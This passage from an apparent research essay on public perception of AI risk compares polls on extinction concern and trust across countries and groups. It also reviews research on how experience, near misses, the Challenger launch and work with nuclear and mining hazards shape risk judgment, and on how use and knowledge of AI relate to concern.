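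Roser also overinterprets the survival question. He takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, which is slightly different. Naming a single danger and asking how concerned people are about it may suggest to them that some concern is normal. The result does show that most people are willing to say they are concerned about the danger when a pollster names it.

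### Why survival can worry most people and still rank low

Polls that ask people to compare dangers seem to contradict the 73%. In the YouGov poll about technology, twice as many people were concerned about misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%) as about the end of the human race. People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were also more worried about biased decisions and lost jobs than about extinction.

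Both can be true of the same people. Suppose 100 people have the following levels of worry, from 0 to 10, and anyone at 4 or above tells a pollster they are at least "somewhat concerned".

| Group | Misinformation | Job losses | Human survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 13 people | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 people | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If a pollster asks "How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival?", 73% will say they are concerned. If the pollster asks "Which of these three worries you most?", 13% will name survival and 87% will name misinformation. The same people can give both sets of answers without changing their minds or answering carelessly, because the first question compares each person's worry with a fixed threshold and the second compares it with their other worries. A headline could therefore say that most people fear extinction or that hardly anyone does,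 depending on the question.

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

Those figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. So roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are small and rounded, so these two rates are hardly distinguishable. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether people treat it as a leading political issue.

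One explanation is that many respondents do not mean "likely" very seriously, since their answer has no consequences for them. YouGov has also found that 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figure was 62% for an act of God, 44% for AI and 25% for an alien invasion, and AI ranked seventh of the nine causes listed. But "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong. People choose their top issues partly by what they think an election can change, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Some may therefore fear a disaster but see no candidate who would prevent it.

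### Whether concern fell as use spread

If people simply got used to AI, concern should have fallen as more of them used it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%.

Concern about AI held steady in Pew Research Center's polls, with 50% more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% a year later, a change within the margin of error. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good changed more. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm than good in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. The figure was 53% in September. Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and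 then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults.

Worry about extinction dipped for a while. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question and found 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a similar question in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. The last figure may come from a different pollster, so the size of the dip is uncertain.

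Since then concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of concerned liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of concerned conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Familiarity with AI is a poor explanation for this difference unless liberals and conservatives had very different experiences of it. The change of president in 2025 and the administration's support for rapid development may have had more to do with it, since people often judge a policy by who is promoting it, but the poll does not test this. The parties differ less on what they want done. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritise keeping it under human control.

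These trends describe the whole population. Concern could have fallen among people who started using AI while rising among everyone else, and the national figure would not show it.

### Why countries differ

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (June 2026) covers 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about products and services that use AI, and more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Across all the countries, 50% were nervous and about as many were excited, often the same people. In Great Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos found that attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since.

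Two other surveys found the same divide, but not the same overall mood. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported on a Gallup study in which optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, that found pessimism about jobs and inequality. Both findings can hold, because a person can expect AI to make life better in general and still expect it to take jobs.

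Under the psychometric paradigm, dread would be the first explanation to consider, but none of these surveys measured it. The closest term they used was "nervous", which may not be equally strong in every language. The paradigm's other factor, unknown risk, fits the pattern badly. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. If unfamiliarity caused fear, people in the richer countries would be calmer, but *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in the Gallup study, people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful.

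Trust in institutions is more closely related to attitudes toward AI. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans expect less of AI and are more sceptical. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans also said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

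However, the trusting countries also expect more from AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) suggested that excitement was tied to a country's economic outlook. People who have seen living standards rise quickly may trust their government, welcome technology and also expect to gain from it. Thirty or so countries are too few to separate these influences.

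Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. They asked about support for six military uses of AI, one lethal and one non-lethal at each of three degrees of automation: AI that advises a human, AI that acts with a human in the loop, and AI that acts alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. People in all nine countries supported fully autonomous lethal force least.

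Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support across the six uses, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous lethal use. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people were slightly more inclined to support it. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but necessary. This is plausible, but the result could also reflect some people's tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

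Expected benefit therefore has the best evidence, with two reservations. Jungherr and colleagues studied support for military AI, not worry about AI in general. Their strongest result also concerns differences between people, and may not explain differences between countries. The nine countries they studied differed only moderately in support, and the differences were partly geopolitical. In Europe, for instance, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. Trust in institutions remains a reasonable second candidate, and no one has fairly tested dread across countries.

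### Groups within the public

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* applied latent class analysis to 5,255 American adults' answers to nine Pew survey questions about the risks and benefits of AI, and found four groups. The method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and estimates the groups that best account for the combinations of answers people gave.

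| Profile | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% |

Groups that were more concerned about AI also considered local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, more serious. The researchers read this as support for cultural theory and its emphasis on worldviews. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve worldviews. Some people are sensitive to risks of every kind, as Sjöberg argued, and some use the strong end of any scale they are given. However, the groups' answers about whether AI or humans drive better followed their trust in AI more than their level of concern.

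Age, sex and education are weak predictors of how worried a person is about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns over AI, and demographics explained only 8% of the variation in their overall concern. It also found no significant effect of political alignment, though the 2026 polls now show a partisan gap.

The pattern by age has changed too. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* lists older people among the more concerned groups in earlier research, and older Germans saw more risk in Brauner and colleagues' survey. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, 53% of those aged 18 to 29 gave a negative answer about AI and 9% a positive one. Among those aged 65 and over, 32% were negative and 21% positive. Young adults have more reason to worry about starting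 a career, so the two age groups may be thinking of different harms. The youngest group had only 222 people, but the gap is large, and Gallup also found that young adults cooled most toward AI.

### What the polls do not ask

Most polls measure reactions to AI with a single word, usually "concerned", whereas the psychometric paradigm uses nine scales. A person may tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited because they dread AI, because it is new, because they think scientists do not understand it, or because they have no say in how their employer uses it. The polls cannot show which of these reasons explains the concern, so a government would not know whether to respond with better safety testing, more explanation or a right to refuse.

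AP-NORC asked about priorities for government, and about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. That result shows how much people value control, but not how much control they think anyone has now. Quinnipiac's contrast between human misuse (52%) and autonomous agents (33%) gives some indication of where people expect harm to come from, but someone who fears misuse may dread it as much as others dread a machine acting alone.

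Pollsters could fix much of this cheaply. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults, in a single survey, how worried they were about AI's negative effects, how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and 50 years, and which threats to human existence they thought most likely. Researchers can compare each person's answers to see whether the people who worry most also think extinction most likely. If the next such survey added questions on dread, novelty and control, researchers could also see which of these are associated with concern.

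## What experience with a hazard does to judgment of it

Judging whether people's calm about a hazard is well founded or complacent requires an outside check, which polls do not provide. Records on fires, vaccines, space shuttles and mines are more useful because they sometimes show whether the people closest to the danger judged it well.

### Where experience improves judgment

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an experienced professional deserves trust under two conditions. The surroundings must offer cues that reliably go with outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds.

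Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified cues they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters do not meet it either. The experts Philip Tetlock followed for years predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

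Weather forecasting is the standard example of a well-calibrated profession. Forecasters who give a 30% chance of rain know by the next day whether it rained, and then they forecast again. Someone who makes one forecast a day, spread evenly over ten levels of probability, will say "30%" about 36 times a year. If they are well calibrated, it will rain on about 11 of those days, and they would easily notice if it rained on 18, or half of them. American forecasters' rain probabilities closely match how often it rains. But forecasters are less successful with hail, which is much rarer, than with routine rain and temperature. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think that most professions have it.

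Experience can build a narrow skill. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a diagram listed all the reasons a car might fail to start. Laypeople thought the diagram was about as complete with half of the causes deleted as with none deleted. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did about as badly. Their work gives them quick feedback on each fault they repair, but it doesn't test whether they can list every fault that might occur.

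People also cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have the skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Feedback can also reinforce a mistake. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

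### Odds learned from a description and odds learned from use

A person can learn how likely something is by reading the odds or by experiencing it repeatedly. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that these two ways of learning can lead to very different decisions.

They had 100 students at the Technion in Israel choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. Each student faced three of six problems, so each percentage below comes from 25 people. The table shows the four problems in which one option was certain.

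| Gamble | Certain alternative | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the students who had sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. The last row is the most like a hazard, and in it the students who learned about the large loss from experience were twice as likely to risk it as those who read about it.

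One reason is that the students sampled very little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem. In small samples a rare event usually turns up less often than its probability implies, and 78% of the students saw it less often than expected. In the last problem, all 12 of the students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent clicks also influenced choices more than earlier ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent outcomes a person has seen. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

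Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the gap comes from sampling error, with students responding sensibly to samples that happened to contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't explain all of the underweighting. The dispute matters for theories of choice, but much less for hazards, because a worker who has never seen an accident will underrate the risk on either account. The "rare" events in the experiment also had fairly high probabilities, between 2.5% and 20%. Real accidents are often thousands of times rarer, so a person's own experience is likely to mislead them more.

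Hertwig and colleagues suggested that this may be why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. They cited official figures that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents read these figures on a website. Doctors know them too, but also remember many vaccinated children who were fine.

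After 5,000 vaccinations, a doctor will almost certainly have seen a high fever, if the rate really is one in 1,000. But there is a 70% chance that the doctor has never seen a seizure. The doctor can therefore learn about the risk of fever from experience, but has to rely on a description for the risk of seizures, as the parents do.

The gap also means that the public, who know a hazard from descriptions, may give its rare disasters too much weight, while practitioners, who know it from daily use, may give them too little.

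### What a clean record can show

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it works 500 times in a row is 0.999^500, or 61%. Of 100 people who each use it 500 times, about 61 will see no failure, 30 will see one and 9 will see more than one. The 61 will have seen a failure rate of zero, and the 30 will have seen a rate of 1 in 500, twice the true one. The group's average of half a failure each matches the true rate, but most of its members will have seen no failures.

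A record of 500 uses without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200, which is five times the true one, though the 61 might take it as proof that the machine is very safe. At that rate, the chance of such a record would be 0.995^500, or 8%, and statisticians usually rule out a rate only if that chance is below 5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* uses without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, so it would take about 3,000 clean uses to show that the machine fails less often than once in 1,000.

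A clean record is still evidence about the failure rate, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that the rate is zero. Someone who initially thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after 500 clean uses, put the chance of failure on the next use at 1 in 502. That is about twice the true rate, so this person would err on the side of caution.

Driving encourages this mistake. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that people who speed or tailgate make trip after trip without an accident, which seems to prove their skill, while the news shows accidents happening to others. Most drivers think they are better than average, much as the Italian IT staff thought they were less at risk than their peers.

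### Near misses

A near miss is an event that would have ended in disaster if not for luck. It ought to be more informative than an ordinary success because it shows how things can go wrong, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often treat it as a success.

In one study, students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who had none.

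People can reasonably relax a little after a near miss. Suppose half the houses in a town are sturdy, with a 10% chance of damage in each storm, and half are weak, with a 50% chance. An owner who does not know which kind they have should expect a 30% chance of damage. If the house comes through a storm unharmed, the chance that it is sturdy rises from 50% to 64%, and the expected chance of damage in the next storm falls to 24%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained their results, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. If so, everyone involved can know the statistics and still not act on them.

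Professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after near misses, according to a Newswise press release about research on floods and hurricanes. The research, *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), attributed the lower concern to information about events that had ended well by luck.

But near misses don't always make people complacent. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon cites that study in *Close encounters* and explains that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret their escape. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide short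 of a house, the owner may conclude that the house can withstand mudslides, or that the next one could destroy it. Dillon's research found that people who saw an escape as a disaster that almost happened prepared more for the next one than people who saw it as a disaster avoided. An organisation that wants to learn from near misses should therefore describe how close each one came to causing harm.

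### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. According to Motherboard, the shuttle had flown 24 missions by then, and engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches, though never enough damage to cause a catastrophe.

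The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened next the normalisation of deviance. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, she argued that NASA's engineers and managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives or break their own rules. The design did not allow for gas to reach the seals. When gas did reach them, engineers analysed the damage, decided the joint could tolerate it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next damaged seal then looked normal, because its damage was within what they had already accepted. Slightly worse damage could become acceptable in the same way, so the standard could fall in small steps without anyone deciding to lower it.

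The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were much weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 10 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened 8% of the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of that chance ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Two of the 135 missions that shuttles eventually flew ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimates were far closer, so working with the hardware seems to have improved their judgment, even though it did not stop the launch.

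The near misses were also more common in the cold, but nobody established this in time. The commission found damage from hot gas on all four of the flights with the coldest joints, but on only three of the other twenty. *Challenger* launched on a much colder morning than any of them. The night before, engineers had argued against launching in the cold, but they looked mainly at the flights with damage, and the link with temperature is clear only when the undamaged flights are included.

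### People who live or work with a hazard

If familiarity simply calmed people, those who live near reactors or work in mines should see less risk there. The evidence is more mixed.

Song, Kim and Koo (2026), in *Structural Dependence and Attitudinal Divergence*, analysed a 2009 survey of 26,663 people in the 27 countries then in the European Union. They compared the ten countries that got more than 30% of their electricity from nuclear power with the other 17. People in the nuclear countries thought nuclear power riskier but accepted it more, apparently because they saw more benefit in it and trusted those in charge more. Acceptance in this survey is therefore a poor sign of low concern. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Hungary, which are in the nuclear group, are also fairly close to Chernobyl, and this may have raised their ratings of risk. Within the nuclear countries, people living near a nuclear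 facility tended to be more accepting. France and Belgium had some of the lowest acceptance rates in the group, although both depend heavily on nuclear power.

Residents may also know less than they think. In *Radiation knowledge and anxiety levels among residents*, Guo and Xuan interviewed 751 people living within 30 km of China's Sanmen plant, which has the world's first AP1000 reactor. On average, they answered 2.76 of seven questions about radiation correctly. Those who called their knowledge "moderate" typically got five right, those who called it fairly good got four, and those who considered themselves very knowledgeable got three, though this last group had only 12 people, so its figure is unreliable. More educated residents knew more on average and were also more anxious about the plant.

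The accompanying quiz on nuclear energy should carry less weight. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, which melted the cores at Fukushima, but the quiz's published answer key counts as correct the statement that a reactor stops releasing heat as soon as it shuts down. Residents who knew about this heat would have lost a point.

In *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues (2022) used the nine psychometric scales to survey miners at two phosphate mines, one in Jordan and one in Egypt. The 345 usable responses produced the usual dread and unknown factors. Miners rated occupational disease as the greatest risk (4.08 on a seven-point scale), above equipment accidents (3.50), explosives (3.45) and landslides (3.36). They rated noise and vibration lowest (3.15). Such disease often takes years to appear, and 87%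 of the miners had under five years' experience, so much of their concern about it probably came from what others had told them.

These ratings cannot show whether miners grow used to danger. Alrawad and colleagues did not ask outsiders the same questions or compare new miners with old ones, and only seven of the 360 respondents had worked there for more than ten years.

### Four reasons why insiders might worry less

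Where people who work with a hazard do worry less than outsiders, there are at least four possible explanations, each of which makes different predictions. Staff at a nuclear plant, for example, may have learned that the danger is small. They may have got used to it through years without an accident, which psychologists call habituation. People who were never worried may be more likely to take the job. Or staff may have a stake in the industry and find it uncomfortable to think badly of their employer. This last explanation may help explain why toxicologists in industry tend to see less risk in chemicals than those in universities.

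| Explanation | Concern on the first day | Concern after some years | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real knowledge | Like other people's | Lower for small dangers, higher for large ones | Better answers to questions that someone can check |
| Habituation | Like other people's | Lower for every daily danger, large or small | Fewer precautions, without better answers |
| Self-selection | Already low | Unchanged in each person | Worried people turn down the job or leave |
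| Interest in the industry | Lower once they depend on the job | Low while they depend on it | Views change when people change employer |

In a survey taken at one time, self-selection can easily look like habituation. Suppose half the people in a town worry about its chemical plant, and the plant hires 40 calm people and 10 worried ones. The workforce is 80% calm, compared with 50% of the town, before anyone has worked a day. If 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the calm staff leave each year, about three worried people and 29 calm ones will remain after three years, so about 90% will be calm. The longest-serving staff will look the least concerned, as though the job had calmed them, although nobody has changed their mind.

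To separate the four explanations, researchers would need to survey people before they start the job and for years afterwards, including those who leave. They would also need to ask questions with known answers, such as how often a particular valve fails. None of the surveys of miners or residents above did this. Calm among insiders is therefore, on its own, equally weak evidence that a hazard is safe or that the insiders are complacent.

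### When familiarity should help and when it should mislead

One way to test a person's calm about a hazard is to estimate how many failures they would have seen by now if it were as bad as its critics fear. If critics fear a failure in every 200 uses, someone with 5,000 uses should have seen about 25, so a clean record is strong evidence against the critics. If they fear one reactor meltdown in every 1,000 years of operation, 96% of operators who spend 40 years at one reactor would retire without seeing one. An operator's calm is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of meltdowns, though it may be well founded for leaks and faulty pumps.

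Failures also have to be visible soon enough, and clearly enough, for people to connect them with their cause. Someone who mishandles a power saw learns at once, but someone who breathes dust at work for twenty years may blame the resulting illness on smoking or age, and may have left the job before it appears.

Pooling many people's records can make up for one person's experience being too small a sample. A thousand doctors who report every seizure after vaccination will learn a rate that almost none of them could learn alone. Pooling works only if people also report the uses that went well, as the shuttle's temperature record shows, and report near misses as failures that luck prevented. Training can also help. Fire commanders learn from fires they have only imagined or heard about, and a simulator lets reactor staff practise for accidents they will probably never meet.

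Kahneman and Klein noticed that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for errors, tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Complacency is more likely when accidents are rare, the harm falls on someone else and people treat each safe year as a reason to relax a precaution. It is also more likely when conditions change but people keep relying on the old safety record, which is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. The 24 shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster provided very little evidence about the safety of a launch in freezing weather.

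## How familiarity with AI changes concern about it

People can be familiar with AI because they use it, know how it works, or know the arguments about its risks. An engineer may build AI systems without ever having read an argument that they could escape human control, and a philosopher who knows those arguments well may hardly ever use a chatbot.

Each kind of familiarity could raise or lower concern. People who use AI may come to rely on it, or may keep noticing its mistakes. Learning how it works may make it less mysterious, but students also learn that its makers can't fully explain what it does. Someone who reads the arguments about its dangers may find them alarming or far-fetched. Researchers often measure only one of these kinds of familiarity, or combine all three into a single score.

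### Using AI

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Participants rated their support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence from 1 to 4. In 2020 they also received a familiarity score from 0 to 5, based on whether they used AI at home or at work, whether they thought of themselves as using algorithms when a service such as Netflix suggests a film, and whether they correctly answered two questions about AI. About 65% scored 0 or 1, and only three people scored 5.

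People with high scores supported autonomous vehicles 9% more than people with low scores, surgery 10% more and cyber defence 6% more. The score had no reliable link with support for weapons. When Horowitz and colleagues tested each part of the score, they found that use of AI accounted for most of the result. The two knowledge questions were not significantly linked to support for any of the four technologies. The researchers suspect that the questions were too hard, and two questions are a crude test of knowledge anyway. People who used AI at home or at work were more supportive of autonomous weapons, a link that the combined score had hidden.

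Experience of handing over a task also seemed to matter. Of the 564 people who had never used a ride-sharing app such as Uber before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. Horowitz and colleagues think someone who already lets a stranger drive finds it easier to let a machine drive. But people who try one new service may also be keen to try others.

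The paper, subtitled *How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, has weaker evidence for contempt than for trust. Contempt here refers to the idea that people resist automation of things they are used to doing themselves. The 123 people without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of autonomous vehicles than licensed drivers (2.52 against 2.37), but the difference was not statistically significant.

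Support is also a poor guide to concern, as attitudes to nuclear power in Europe show. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, asked about risk directly. They analysed ratings from 3,915 members of a randomly recruited Dutch panel, who scored how risky and how helpful more automated decision-making in healthcare would be, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.82 for risky and 3.51 for helpful. The table shows how each of three kinds of familiarity was related to these ratings, after adjusting for the other two and for age, sex and education.

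| Kind of familiarity | How the researchers measured it | Link with "helpful" | Link with "risky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | How often people consult a chatbot about their health | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Acquaintance with AI | How familiar people say they are with generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| AI literacy | How well people say they can recognise and handle AI, for example on websites | 0.05 | Not significant |

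The figures are standardised, so −0.11, for example, means that people one standard deviation above average in chatbot use rated the risk 0.11 standard deviations lower, which is less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. With almost 4,000 respondents, even differences this small are statistically significant.

People who consulted chatbots about their health saw a little less risk in automated healthcare, while people who said they knew about AI saw a little more. One likely reason is that the scale measuring knowledge of AI included deepfakes (faked images, video or audio), which are one of AI's harms. People who said they knew about AI also thought automated decisions would be more helpful, so knowing about AI seems to make people think of more consequences, good and bad. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 10,294 Chinese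 adults, where people who were generally ready to trust automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI.

The Dutch result on chatbots could arise because people who think AI is dangerous in medicine are unlikely to ask it about their symptoms. Few people consulted chatbots about their health (the average was 1.33 on a scale where 1 means never), so the finding mostly compares a minority of early users with everyone else.

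### Knowing how AI works

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) examined whether people who know more about AI are keener to use it. Because people can say they understand AI without understanding it, most of the paper's seven studies used multiple-choice tests to measure knowledge. The studies mostly found that people who knew less were keener to use AI, although 64% of 301 people asked online to guess the result expected the opposite. The correlations in this table are calculated from the published test statistics.

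| Participants | Measure of interest in AI | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to have a chatbot help write four assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 Mechanical Turk workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 people recruited online | Interest in AI products and services | −0.07 |

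The undergraduates' willingness to use the chatbot, rated on a five-point scale, was 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer out of 25, or about half a point lower for ten more correct answers. Across 27 countries, the public was less receptive to AI where AI skills were higher. That link was about 40% weaker after adjusting for each country's level of development.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a feeling that AI is magical. People who don't know that a program can judge whether a joke is funny by matching patterns may think it needs a sense of humour, and be awed that a machine has one. In the last study, the researchers randomly assigned people to consider either tasks that seem to need human qualities or tasks that don't. Less knowledgeable people preferred AI more for the first kind and less for the second, as the explanation predicts.

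The fourth study in the table is the most useful because it also measured fear. People who knew less about AI were slightly more interested in using it and more afraid of its impact on humanity (a correlation of −0.11 between knowledge and fear). So low interest in AI does not imply fear of it, and someone can be both afraid of AI and eager to use it.

Careless answers may have distorted some of these results. Someone who ticks boxes at random will do badly on the test and will also report a middling amount of use, even of tools that most people have never tried. A few such people could produce a negative correlation between knowledge and use. The undergraduate study is somewhat reassuring, because its result remained significant without the 42% of students who failed a check on whether they were reading the questions. More importantly, Tully and colleagues never taught anyone about AI, so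 they can't show that people would become less keen, or less afraid, if they learned more.

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, argue that a lack of education about AI is among the greatest drivers of concern that it threatens human existence. They did not test this with a survey of their own. Two of the three list an AI assurance company as their employer. The Dutch and American results give the claim little support. Self-rated literacy was unrelated to perceived risk in the Netherlands, and the American correlation of −0.11 means that knowledge accounts for only about 1% of the differences in fear between people.

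The evidence on students training to work with AI is mixed. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* surveyed 139 students, all but 23 of them in computer science or data science. The technical students were more concerned when a question named a risk. For autonomous weapons, computer science students averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the others 2.74. When the questions described an application without naming a risk, such as a home assistant that learns its owner's habits, the groups' concern did not differ significantly, but the technical students were more willing to adopt the applications.

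The researchers call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity with the field makes students overconfident. This study comes closer than any of the others to finding complacency, but it does not establish it. The two sets of questions covered different things, and someone can worry a great deal about privacy and still think that a particular home assistant is fairly safe. The researchers also did not ask how useful the applications seemed, and the technical students may have seen more benefit in them. Finally, the comparison group had only 23 people, whom other participants had recruited by passing on the link.

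### Developers who use AI every day

Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI, and they can often tell quickly whether its work is good, because a program that doesn't run is easy to notice. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, reports in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that 44% of the developers it surveyed used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

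Developers' opinion of AI tools did not improve as they used them more. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the share with a favourable view fell from 72% to 60% in 2025, when 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% had a favourable view, so opinion had hardly recovered.

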